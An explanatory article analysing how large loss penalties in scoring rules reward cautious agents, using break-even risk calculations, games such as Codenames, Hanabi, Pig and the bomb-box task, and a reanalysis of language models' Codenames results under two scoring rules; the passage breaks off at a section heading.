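# How scoring rules with large penalties for catastrophic moves reward overly cautious agents: evidence from games with instant-loss moves

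## Games with an instant-loss move and how they are scored

An instant-loss move ends the game in defeat, whatever the player achieved before it. Examples are picking the assassin word in the word game Codenames and making a failed play in the card game Hanabi when the team has only one life left. Researchers use both games to test AI systems, and the score they choose for a lost game can determine which of two systems ranks higher.

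Suppose two agents each play 100 games and are scored by the number of turns they take to finish, so lower is better. The fast agent finishes in 6 turns but makes the losing move in 20 games. The slow agent finishes in 8 turns and makes the losing move in only 5. If a lost game counts as 10 turns, the fast agent averages 6.8 and the slow agent 8.1, so the fast agent ranks first. If a lost game counts as 30 turns, the averages become 10.8 and 9.1, and the slow agent ranks first, although neither agent's play has changed.

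The scoring rule is the formula that turns the outcome of a game or task into a number. The loss penalty, L, is the score for a game that ends in an instant loss, which is 10 or 30 turns in the example. The loss rate, p, is the share of games that end this way, here 0.20 for the fast agent and 0.05 for the slow one. A penalty is large when L is much worse than the scores that finished games receive, so an L of zero can be a large penalty if higher scores are better.

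### Codenames

In Codenames, two teams, red and blue, race to find their own words among 25 on the table. Each team has a codemaster and a guesser. The codemasters see a map that assigns nine words to red, eight to blue, seven to neither side (the civilians) and one to the assassin. The guessers see only the words. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) presents software that lets language models play either role under these rules.

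On each turn the codemaster gives a one-word clue and the number of words it fits. In one game that Stephenson and colleagues recorded, the codemaster gave "Hogwarts" with the number 3, and the guesser correctly picked SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. After a correct pick the guesser may continue or stop. An incorrect pick ends the turn. The guesser must make at least one guess and may make up to one more than the clue's number, or any number of guesses if the clue's number is zero. A team wins when all its words have been revealed, and it loses immediately if its guesser picks the assassin.

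Both players therefore control how much risk the team takes. A codemaster who links three words at a time could clear red's nine words in three turns, while clues for one word each would take nine. But a clue for three words fits each of them more loosely, and it may also fit the assassin. The guesser faces the same choice after every correct pick, since one more guess may save a turn or lose the game.

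Many tests use a simpler version with one team and no opponent, in which the score is the number of turns taken and a loss counts as 25. Slow play only adds turns to the score in that version, but in the full game it also gives the other team time to finish. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the sensible amount of risk in the full game depends on the state of the race, because a team that is ahead can give safe clues, while a team about to lose may do best with a risky one.

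### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) because players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

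A player whose turn it is must do one of three things:

- give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and spends one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which succeeds if the card comes next on its colour's stack.

When a play fails in *Hanabi*, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The third failure ends the game, so a play can lose the game instantly only when one life remains. Antoine Bauza's rulebook suggests a harder variant in which the team has only one life, so any failed play loses the game. The rulebook says the team loses when its lives run out but gives no score for a lost game. Researchers have scored such games either as zero (strict scoring) or as the points earned up to then (partial scoring). If the team does not run out of lives, the game ends when all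 five stacks are complete or one round after someone draws the last card.

Players cannot remove the risk with more hints. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team aiming for all 25 points can give at most 29 hints, too few to name both the colour and the rank of every card it needs, so players have to play some cards on partial knowledge.

Players can sometimes calculate the risk of such a play by counting the possible cards. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) work through a case in which hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank between 2 and 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding copies already in view, eight possible cards remain: one red 2, two blue 4s and five that would fail. The play therefore fails with probability 5/8. A good player may do better than these odds, because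 a teammate who hints at a card often means that it is playable. Experienced pairs rely on such conventions.

Both games allow passive play, which means avoiding risky moves by waiting, passing, stopping or doing the minimum. Bauza's rulebook forbids passing, but a Hanabi team can alternate hints and discards until the deck runs out, finishing with all three lives and no points. In a milder form, the team plays only cards it can identify with certainty and discards the rest, which eventually throws away cards needed to complete the stacks. The nearest equivalent in Codenames is to give a clue for one word, guess once and stop. This is still somewhat risky because the guesser has to pick a word every turn.

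### Caution and competence

An agent is more cautious if it accepts less risk of an instant loss for the same gain. It is more competent if it is better at telling safe moves from dangerous ones, which lets it achieve more at the same level of risk. Observers can easily confuse caution with competence because they see only the agent's moves.

Suppose a guesser hears the clue "Hogwarts" with the number 3 on the opening turn, and will not make any optional guess that seems to carry more than a 2 per cent chance of hitting the assassin. An expert who knows the Harry Potter books is nearly sure of SCHOOL, SPELL and LION and takes all three. A novice who knows only that Hogwarts is a school takes SCHOOL and then stops, because one of the 24 remaining words is the assassin and a blind pick carries a risk of about 4 per cent. The two guessers are equally cautious but differ in competence. If the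 limit were 0.1 per cent instead, the expert would not be sure enough of SPELL or LION and would also stop after SCHOOL. Both records would then show one word found, an early stop and no loss, even though only the expert is skilled.

A modest plan also does not protect an agent that misjudges the board. Stephenson and colleagues saw a codemaster run by Llama, Meta's language model, give the clue "Spark" for only two words while BOLT was the assassin. The clue was dangerous because the model had failed to account for the link between "Spark" and BOLT.

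Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, make the same separation outside games, in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They have an agent first report how risky a situation is and then choose an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. They define risk attitude as the step from the reported risk to the action. They criticize ordinary benchmarks for recording only the final action, which makes it impossible to distinguish a model that misreads a risk from one that recognizes it and takes it anyway.

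Signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present, has an older version of the distinction. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* defines the observer's sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of correct detections, F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The observer also has a criterion, the amount of evidence needed before answering yes, which can shift with the rewards and penalties. If false alarms are penalized more heavily, the observer can answer yes less often while seeing exactly as well as before. Models of quick decisions make a similar distinction. *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution* separates the amount of evidence a person waits for from the speed at which that person gathers it, and a slow answer can come from waiting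 for more evidence or from gathering it slowly.

More competence is always welcome, whereas caution can be excessive. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. The standard model of test performance gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency such as risk aversion they multiply two such curves:

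P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency and A rescales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between the two limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and the model reduces to the ordinary ability model. In their illustration, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An agent with too little risk aversion chooses the gamble on $500, and one with too much chooses the certain $10. They label these extremes "reckless" and "paralysed".

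The upper limit depends on the purpose of the choice. In the money example, the aim is the highest average payment, so the $30 gamble is correct. From here on, an agent is called overly cautious if it is more cautious than is best for the purpose the test stands for, even if its caution suits the test's scoring rule. Judging this requires a stated purpose as well as a score. For example, a Codenames guesser who stops after every first word may be playing perfectly under a rule that punishes losses heavily, but may be far too timid if the test is supposed to show who would win a real game against opponents.

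### Three routes from a scoring rule to caution

A large loss penalty can favour caution through ranking, instruction or training. People often treat these as the same effect, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

A scoring rule can rank cautious agents higher without changing how any agent plays, as in the example of the fast agent and the slow one. The agents need not know that a penalty exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which the rule has no penalty for errors. Most question-answering benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore gain some points by luck and outscore an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure. To test for a ranking effect, a researcher can score one set of finished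 games under two rules. Stephenson and colleagues gave their language models prompts that explained how to play Codenames but left out the number assigned to a loss, so their one-team games can be used to test which agents the rule favours but not how a model responds to it.

Instruction works on an agent that knows the scoring rule and adapts its play during the test. Kalai and colleagues propose using this deliberately by stating the penalty in each question. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. At exactly 90 per cent confidence, the expected gain from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a model that maximises its expected score will answer above that level and abstain below it. They add that if the threshold is not stated, no single model can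 be best in general unless it is always right, since each threshold calls for a different willingness to guess. Testing whether instruction works requires showing the same agent different penalties and comparing its choices, because the rule would rank an agent above or below its rivals even if the agent ignored the penalty.

Training changes the agent itself. Developers may use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, or they may keep whichever version of a system did best on the benchmark. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) separates research that treats benchmarks as measuring instruments from research that treats them as incentives for the companies being measured. In the paper's model, a designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a laboratory then chooses how much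 of each kind of effort to make. The laboratory's best choice is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv, where v holds the published weights, A records how much each kind of effort improves each item, and C records what the effort costs. If the designer doubles every weight, the laboratory doubles its effort.

That result makes it plausible that a heavily weighted loss would lead developers to favour avoiding losses, but it is a deduction about how a rational laboratory would act, and no agent was observed becoming cautious. To test whether the penalty makes agents cautious, researchers need to train otherwise identical agents under different penalties and compare how they play. A cautious agent at the top of a leaderboard doesn't show this, because it may have been just as cautious before the rule existed. Retesting the trained agents without the penalty would also show whether they stay cautious when caution no longer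 improves their score.

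## Theory: when a large penalty makes inaction the best policy

If a test deducts enough points for a catastrophe, even a skilled agent gets its best average score by doing nothing. The simplest case is a single decision. An agent that acts gains g points with probability 1 − p and loses L points with probability p, while an agent that does nothing scores 0. (Higher scores are better here, so a loss penalty of L means a score of −L.) The expected score from acting is

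(1 − p)g − pL

which is greater than zero only if

p < g / (g + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which acting and not acting have the same expected score. If success earns 1 point, a penalty of 9 gives a break-even risk of 10 per cent, and a penalty of 99 gives 1 per cent. Kalai and colleagues pair a penalty of 9 with a 90 per cent confidence threshold, which is the same result stated as the chance of being right.

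Only the ratio of L to g matters, so a penalty that looks small can still be severe. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores factual questions with a rule that can deduct 0.85 points for a wrong answer and give only 0.15 for a correct one. Because "I don't know" scores 0, a system should then answer only if its risk of error is below 15 per cent.

A rule can also be severe without negative scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their earlier paper, that deducting L points for an error creates the same incentive as giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and nothing for an error. A penalty of 3, for example, is equivalent to 75 per cent credit for "I don't know", and both rules rank the agents in the same order.

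The same calculation works when lower scores are better. Suppose a Codenames guesser expects the team to finish in 8 turns if it stops now, and in 7 if one more guess succeeds. If hitting the assassin counts as 25 turns, the guess either saves 1 turn or adds 17, so the break-even risk is 1/18, or about 6 per cent. If hitting the assassin counts as 10 turns, it adds only 2, and the break-even risk rises to 1/3.

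### How the scores stop separating agents

Two hypothetical agents can each earn 1 point by acting. The skilled one causes a catastrophe 2 per cent of the time and the unskilled one 40 per cent of the time. Each knows its own risk and chooses whichever option has the higher expected score.

| Loss penalty (L) | Break-even risk | Best expected score at 2% risk | Best expected score at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
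| 0 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.80 | 0 (does nothing) |
| 99 | 1% | 0 (does nothing) | 0 (does nothing) |

At L = 99 both agents do nothing and score 0, although one would be twenty times as likely as the other to cause a catastrophe if they acted. A moderate penalty widens the gap between their scores, from 0.38 points with no penalty to 0.95 at L = 1.5, where the unskilled agent stops acting. The gap then shrinks as the penalty lowers the skilled agent's score, and it reaches zero at L = 49.

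These figures assume that agents know their own risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule gives agents a reason to use that knowledge but does not supply it. If both agents acted anyway at L = 99, they would average −1 and −39. Their scores would differ again, but a do-nothing baseline would score higher than both.

Real systems sometimes score below that baseline. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test and stated the scoring rule with each question. With a penalty of 1 for an error, all four had positive average scores. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero. The low scores correctly reflected the models' overconfidence, but a program with no knowledge would have outranked all four by answering "I don't know" to every question.

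The break-even risk can affect an agent's rank even if the agent doesn't know the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates commercial products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so the break-even risk of error is 20 per cent. The products received only the questions, and the evaluators applied the penalty afterwards.

### The bomb-box game

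In many tasks, an agent chooses how much to do, and raising the penalty makes it do gradually less until it does nothing. *The “bomb” risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) presents a game of this kind, designed to measure people's attitudes to risk. One of 100 boxes holds a bomb. The player chooses how many boxes to open, k, and earns a fixed amount for each, or nothing if one of them holds the bomb. The bomb goes off only after the player has stopped, so opening a box gives no clue to where the bomb is.

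With one point per box and an added deduction of L for hitting the bomb, the expected score is

E(k) = k(1 − k/100) − Lk/100 = k(100 − L − k)/100

This curve is zero at k = 0 and at k = 100 − L, and it peaks halfway between them. The best number of boxes is therefore

k = (100 − L)/2

With no added deduction (L = 0), as in the original game, the best choice is to open 50 boxes, for an expected score of 25. At L = 40, the best choice is to open 30 boxes, for an expected score of 9. At L = 100, the best choice is to open none.

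The player should stop when the risk of opening the next box exceeds the break-even risk. Suppose the first k boxes were safe. (If they weren't, the player has already lost and the next box changes nothing.) The bomb is in one of the other 100 − k boxes, so the next box carries a risk of 1/(100 − k). A safe box would add 1 point, but hitting the bomb would lose the player the k points already earned and L more, so the break-even risk is 1/(1 + k + L). Each box opened raises the risk and lowers the break-even risk. With L = 0, the 50th box has a risk of 1/51 against a break-even risk of 1/50, and it is the last box worth opening. With L = 99, even the first box only breaks even, because its risk and the break-even risk are both 1 per cent.

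The prospect of losing points already earned therefore discourages risk even when the rule deducts nothing further. Under strict scoring in Hanabi, a team with 20 points and one life left that makes an uncertain play on the last turn risks all 20 points to gain 1. The play improves the team's expected score only if the chance of failure is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Under partial scoring, a failed play would lose no points, so the team should try it however poor the odds.

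### How risk compounds

A game usually contains many risky moves. If each carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n moves is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1 per cent per move becomes about 10 per cent over 10 moves, 39 per cent over 50 and 63 per cent over 100. A larger risk builds up faster, as in the dice game Pig. A player rolls a die as many times as they like and adds up the points, but rolling a 1 ends the turn and wipes out that turn's points. The risk is 1/6 on each roll and reaches 60 per cent over five rolls.

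For a given penalty, the break-even risk per move is lower in a longer task because risk compounds across moves. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing 20 moves safely and loses 9 for a catastrophe. The break-even risk for the whole task is still 10 per cent, but that allows only about 0.5 per cent per move. With a penalty of 99 points, the limit is about 0.05 per cent per move, or one catastrophe in 2,000 moves.

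Slower play adds turns, so it reduces the total risk only if it makes each turn sufficiently safer. Take a bold Codenames team that finishes in 7 turns but hits the assassin in 22 per cent of its games, and a cautious team that finishes in 9 turns and hits it in 8 per cent. If the risk is the same on every turn, it is about 3.5 per cent per turn for the bold team and about 0.9 per cent for the cautious team. If the cautious team had cut its risk only to 3 per cent per turn, it would have hit the assassin in 24 per cent of its games, more than the bold team.

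In real games the risk also changes from move to move, so the formula is only a rough guide. A Codenames board, for example, has fewer words later in the game, and the remaining ones may be harder to connect. The exact probability of surviving is the product of the probabilities of surviving each move.

### Low loss rate and low variance

People often describe a rule of this kind as rewarding consistency, but an average does not reward low variance as such. If a team takes T turns when it finishes and a loss counts as L turns, its average is

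(1 − p)T + pL

If a loss counts as L = 25 turns, the bold team averages 0.78 × 7 + 0.22 × 25 = 10.96 turns. The cautious team averages 0.92 × 9 + 0.08 × 25 = 10.28 and ranks first. The order would reverse if a loss counted as fewer than about 20 turns.

The cautious team's scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 turns against 7.5 for the bold team. But it ranks higher because it loses fewer games, which also reduces the variance. A team that always finishes in 9 turns has the same average as a less consistent team that finishes in 5 or 13 equally often. A team that hits the assassin in every game has no variance, but it comes last with an average of 25.

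Reducing a team's loss rate can increase the variance of its results. The variance due to losses is p(1 − p)(L − T)², where p is the loss rate, and it is greatest when the team loses half its games. A team that cuts its loss rate from 90 to 50 per cent therefore improves its average but becomes less consistent.

An agent can choose cautiously without being risk-averse in the sense used in decision theory. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed reward to a gamble with the same average. A risk-neutral agent maximises its average score, but it will still avoid risky moves under a large penalty because those moves lower the average.

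The bomb-box game makes the difference concrete. Crosetto and Filippin represent a player's attitude to risk by supposing that x points are worth x^r to that player. At r = 1 the player is risk-neutral. Below 1, each additional point is worth less than the one before, which makes the player risk-averse. With no added deduction, the player's best choice is

k = 100r/(1 + r)

With no deduction, a risk-neutral player opens 50 boxes, and a player with r = 3/7 opens 30. A risk-neutral player who faces a deduction of 40 also opens 30. An observer who sees only that someone opened 30 boxes therefore cannot tell whether the person's attitude to risk or the scoring rule was the cause.

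### Racing an opponent

The ranking of the bold and cautious teams can change when they race an opponent. Hitting the assassin then carries no greater penalty than losing to a faster opponent. If the opponent always finishes in 8 turns, the bold team, which finishes in 7, wins unless it hits the assassin, so it wins 78 per cent of games. The cautious team needs 9 turns and never wins. If the opponent needs 10 turns, the bold team still wins 78 per cent, but the cautious team wins 92 per cent.

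Which team is better therefore depends on the opponents. If some opponents take 8 turns and the rest take 10, the cautious team wins more games overall only when at least 85 per cent of opponents take 10. Its average of 10.28 turns does not show this. Real opponents also sometimes hit the assassin, so the cautious team would win a few games even against fast ones. Stephenson and colleagues concluded from their own games that counting a loss as 25 turns encourages cautious play, whereas the two-team race appears to encourage the opposite.

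According to *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011), a sports team that expects to score less than its opponent should accept more variance, even if that lowers its expected score further. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) adds that the favourite should reduce variance and may give up some expected points to do so. Its simplest example compares two-point shots that succeed 60 per cent of the time with three-point shots that succeed 40 per cent of the time. Both are worth 1.2 points on average, so ten shots of either kind yield an average of 12 points. But a team that needs at least 18 points from ten shots succeeds 17 per cent of the time with three-point shots and only 5 per cent of the time with two-point shots. If the team needs only 8 points, two-point shots are better, succeeding 95 per cent of the time against 83 per cent.

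In Pig, the best amount of risk changes during a game. A player who wants the most points per turn should stop at 20, because another roll has one chance in six of losing those 20 points and five chances in six of gaining 4 on average, so the expected gain is zero. But the object is to reach 100 points before the opponent. *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) describes a position in which the opponent has 99 points and the player has 78, plus 20 collected this turn. Any roll except a 1 wins at once, so rolling again gives the player at least a 5/6 chance of winning, while stopping gives the opponent a 5/6 chance of winning on the next roll.

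In *Optimal Play of the Dice Game Pig*, Todd Neller and Clif Presser calculated the best decision for every position in the game. Always ending a turn at 20 points is close to the best policy only while both scores are low. A player who is far behind should take more risk, and one who is well ahead should take less. Ignoring the scores reduces the chance of winning moderately. The starting player wins 53 per cent of games when both players play perfectly, but only 47.8 per cent when the starter always stops at 20 against a perfect opponent. An agent tuned to maximise its average score may therefore compete reasonably well and still make bad decisions near the end of a close game.

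Economists have studied the same incentive in contests where competitors choose how much risk to take. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) trace the idea to a 2002 paper by Hvide and report that theory predicts widespread risk-taking. A leaderboard can become such a contest if only first place counts and each agent plays few games. The bold Codenames team has a 29 per cent chance of avoiding the assassin for five games, and it would then average 7 turns, which the cautious team cannot match.

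### Costly inaction and skill

Inaction scored zero in the first calculation, but waiting often has a cost. If doing nothing costs c points, acting is better when

p < (g + c)/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 99, a penalty of 9 for doing nothing raises the break-even risk from 1 to 10 per cent. The agent with a 2 per cent risk should now act, for an expected score of −1, while the agent with a 40 per cent risk should still do nothing and score −9. The two agents again receive different scores, even though the penalty for losing has not changed.

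Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, shows the same effect over a sequence of moves. A robot crosses a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and slips to one side or the other the rest of the time, so the robot may fall into the bad exit by accident. Gao keeps the exits fixed and varies the cost of each step:

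- If a step costs less than about 0.02, the best policy takes no risk at all. Next to the bad exit, the robot pushes against a wall until it happens to slip to safety.
- At 0.04 per step, the robot still takes the long way round but accepts a small risk.
- Between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit even where it might slip into the bad one.
- Above about 1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, including the bad one.

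If each step earns points instead, the best policy is never to leave. A test that rewards an agent just for surviving can produce passive play even without a large penalty.

The argument also weakens when skill can lower the risk. Suppose an expert in the bomb-box game can identify 60 boxes that are certainly safe. Opening those 60 scores 60 points whatever the penalty, while a player without this knowledge can expect 25 points at L = 0, 9 at L = 40 and 0 at L = 100. A larger penalty therefore widens the gap between them. Agents score the same only when even the best one cannot get its risk below the break-even level, as with the agent that had a 2 per cent risk at L = 99.

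The right size for a penalty in a test depends on how good the agents are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem for cars that learn by trial and error. Under a heavy collision penalty, staying parked may correctly be the best policy for a car that drives poorly, but a parked car gains no driving experience. Once the car drives better, the same penalty no longer keeps it parked. They suggest starting with a better driver or raising the penalty gradually during training, while keeping the final standard fixed.

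### When caution is justified

If the penalty L matches the actual harm of the catastrophe, an agent whose risk is above the break-even level should do nothing, and a scoring rule should rank it above a bolder agent. Kalai and colleagues give the example that a wrong answer about an elevator's capacity can do far more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather because the risk is too high.

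The agent is overly cautious only if the test's penalty exceeds the real harm. Suppose success is worth 1 point, a catastrophe does 9 points of real harm, and the test deducts 99 points for it. Agents with a 1 to 10 per cent risk of catastrophe should act in the real task, but they get a better test score by doing nothing. Agents with a higher risk should do nothing in either case. If the test deducted 9 points and the real harm were 99, agents in the 1 to 10 per cent range would score better by acting, even though they should do nothing in the real task.

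The second error is common in research on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour during training, and found that seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway to the destination than to staying parked. They also calculated the break-even risk for each formula and converted it into kilometres driven per collision. Even the strictest formula allowed a collision rate 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the other eight show that a penalty can look large and still be far too small.

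Even when a penalty matches the real harm of a catastrophe, the scores can omit information an evaluator needs. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a success is good, an agent with a 2 per cent risk and an agent with a 40 per cent risk should both decline to act, and both rightly score 0. But a developer choosing which agent to improve would still need to know that the first only has to halve its risk to reach the break-even point of 1 per cent, while the second must make its risk forty times smaller.

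## Codenames: the same language models under two scoring rules

Stephenson and colleagues had the same language models play Codenames under two scoring rules. One counted turns, with a loss counted as 25 turns, and the other counted wins against an opposing team. Of the four models that played under both rules, the most cautious ranked first by turns and third by wins, while the boldest ranked last by turns and second by wins.

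Stephenson and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and published the study in *IEEE Transactions on Games* in 2025. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are evidence about scoring rules, not about how well AI systems play Codenames today.

### How the two versions worked

In the single-team version, a red pair plays without an opponent, and its score is counted in turns. The pair loses if it reveals the assassin or every blue word, but every loss came from the assassin. In the two-team version, a red pair and a blue pair play the full game, and each side is scored by the share of games it wins.

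The penalty for a smaller mistake also differs. Picking a blue word only ends the turn in the single-team version, but in the two-team version it also brings the opponent one word closer to winning.

Each pairing played 100 games on the same 100 boards. In the single-team version, GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini-1.5 (Google), Sonnet-3.5 (Anthropic) and Llama-3.1 (Meta) played in all 16 combinations of codemaster and guesser. Five other models played this version only with copies of themselves, because of cost or usage limits. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and its 100 games cost $288. In the two-team version, the codemaster and guesser on a team were always the same model. Each of the four main models played against all four, including itself, both as red, which always moves first, and as blue.

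Stephenson and colleagues measured a codemaster's boldness by its average clue number, which is how many words it tried to link with each clue. They also recorded how often a guesser stopped before reaching the clue's number and how often it made the one extra guess the rules allow.

The clue number is a rough measure of risk. It tends to fall during a game as the team runs out of words to link. Gemini and Sonnet both averaged 2.72 on the first turn, but Gemini's numbers then became much smaller. A codemaster can also link more words than its guesser will attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 3.40 words per clue, but its guesser made only about two guesses per turn.

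### Results when a loss counts as 25 turns

These are the single-team results for five models, each paired with itself:

| Model | Average clue number | Loss rate | Mean turns in won games | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.95 | 13% | 5.93 | 8.41 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.30 | 8% | 8.89 | 10.18 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 1.63 | 14% | 8.00 | 10.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 16% | 7.83 | 10.58 |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 2.02 | 22% | 7.06 | 11.01 |

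Among the four models other than o1-preview, the ranking by mean score is the reverse of the ranking by speed. Sonnet won in the fewest turns and has the worst score. Llama took almost two turns longer to win than Sonnet, but lost 8 games while Sonnet lost 22. The four mean scores are close enough that chance could have changed their order, but the difference in loss rates between Llama and Sonnet is large.

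Bolder codemasters generally lost more games. Across all 21 pairings of language models, Stephenson and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.821 between clue number and loss rate, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. The pairings are not independent, since the same four codemasters account for 16 of them.

### Results when only winning counts

In the two-team version, the four models had these average win rates against all opponents:

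| Model | Moving first | Moving second | Average of both seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.00% | 58.75% | 54.9% |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 56.75% | 50.25% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 46.25% | 49.25% | 47.8% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 41.50% | 46.25% | 43.9% |

Of the four language models that played both versions, Sonnet had the worst single-team score, though two other models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored slightly worse when paired with themselves. In the two-team version, Sonnet was best only when it moved first. Averaged over moving first and second, GPT-4o led Sonnet by too little to show which model is better, and it won 102 of their 200 games against each other. These figures don't fully support Stephenson and colleagues' claim that Sonnet went from the worst language model in the single-team version to the best in the two-team version.

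The rankings still changed a good deal. Of the four models, Llama and Gemini had the two best single-team scores and the two lowest win rates. Sonnet beat Llama 61–39 when it moved first and 56–44 when it moved second.

Sonnet hit the assassin in 35 of the 200 games and Llama in 30, so Sonnet was still slightly more likely to lose that way. The other 135 games ended when all of one team's words were revealed, and Sonnet won 87 of them. Its speed won it more games than its extra assassin hits lost. Under the 25-turn rule, winning several turns sooner does not make up for a loss as easily.

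However, boldness doesn't fully explain the ranking. Gemini gave bolder clues than GPT-4o on average, yet it had the lowest win rate and GPT-4o the highest. GPT-4o and Sonnet also won 67 races each against one another, leaving out games that ended on the assassin, even though Sonnet had been faster in the single-team version. Wrong guesses may be part of the reason. In the single-team games, Sonnet's guesser revealed an average of 1.97 blue words per game, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o's. Against a real opponent, each of those words would have brought the other team closer to winning.

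Three older programs never hit the assassin when paired with themselves. Two of them, Word2Vec and GloVe, represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The third combines them. GloVe averaged 5.24 turns, the combined program 5.53 and Word2Vec 6.81, and they ranked in the same order by win rate in the two-team version. When no agent loses, the loss penalty never applies, and the faster agent ranks higher under both rules.

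### Bold play without more losses

o1-preview is the clearest exception to the link between boldness and losses. Its clue number was close to Sonnet's, but it lost 13 per cent of its games, compared with 22 per cent for Sonnet, and its wins took about one turn fewer. Only four of the 21 pairings lost fewer games. Its guesser was also bold, making the extra guess on 14.2 per cent of turns, while no pairing of the four main models did so on more than 5.7 per cent.

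Some of these extra guesses look like a misunderstanding of the game. In one example, the codemaster gave "Wizard" as a clue for a single word, and the guesser correctly picked STAFF but then also picked HOOD, which belonged to the other team. But o1-preview revealed fewer blue words per game than any other pairing of language models. It took more risks than most and was better at choosing them. Stephenson and colleagues left it out of the two-team version because of the cost, so it is unknown whether it would also have won the most games.

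The GloVe codemaster gives a cleaner comparison because it was about equally bold with both partners. With another copy of GloVe as guesser, its clues covered 1.72 words on average and the team lost none of its 100 games. With Word2Vec as guesser, its clues covered 1.74 words on average, but the team lost 24 per cent of its games and the mean score rose from 5.24 to 12.21. Neither guesser ever stopped early or made an extra guess, so they did not differ in caution either.

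The cause is how these programs choose clues, as Kim, Ruzmaykin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cooperation and Codenames*. The codemaster measures the distance from a possible clue to every word on the board, and accepts the clue only if all the intended words are closer than the nearest wrong word. The guesser then picks whichever word is closest to the clue. If both players use the same distances, the guesser always picks the intended words first. If they use different distances, a clue that looks safe to the codemaster may be closest to the assassin by the guesser's measure. The GloVe and Word2Vec team loses because of this mismatch rather than recklessness, but loss rates alone don't distinguish the two.

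Language models have no such guarantee, and Stephenson and colleagues saw all of them misjudge their own clues. The models often chose a clue that fitted one word well and the others poorly. GPT-4o once gave "Picnic" for two words when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH. The guesser found PLATE, the only one of the three with a strong link to the clue, and then chose JAM, which was wrong.

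A guesser can reduce the risk by stopping early, provided it stops at the right moments. The games in which Sonnet was codemaster show this, since its clue number stayed at about 2 with every partner:

| Guesser for Sonnet's clues | Turns on which it stopped early | Loss rate | Mean turns in won games | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 30% | 6.91 | 12.34 |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 6.9% | 22% | 7.06 | 11.01 |
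| Llama-3.1 | 21.3% | 21% | 7.67 | 11.31 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 18.1% | 18% | 7.38 | 10.55 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini cut the loss rate from 30 to 18 per cent and added only about half a turn to the games the team won. Llama was more cautious than Gemini, stopping even more often, but it was slower and lost slightly more games. GPT-4o giving clues and Gemini guessing had the best score of any combination of the four main models, 9.81.

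### Whether the rule changed how the models played

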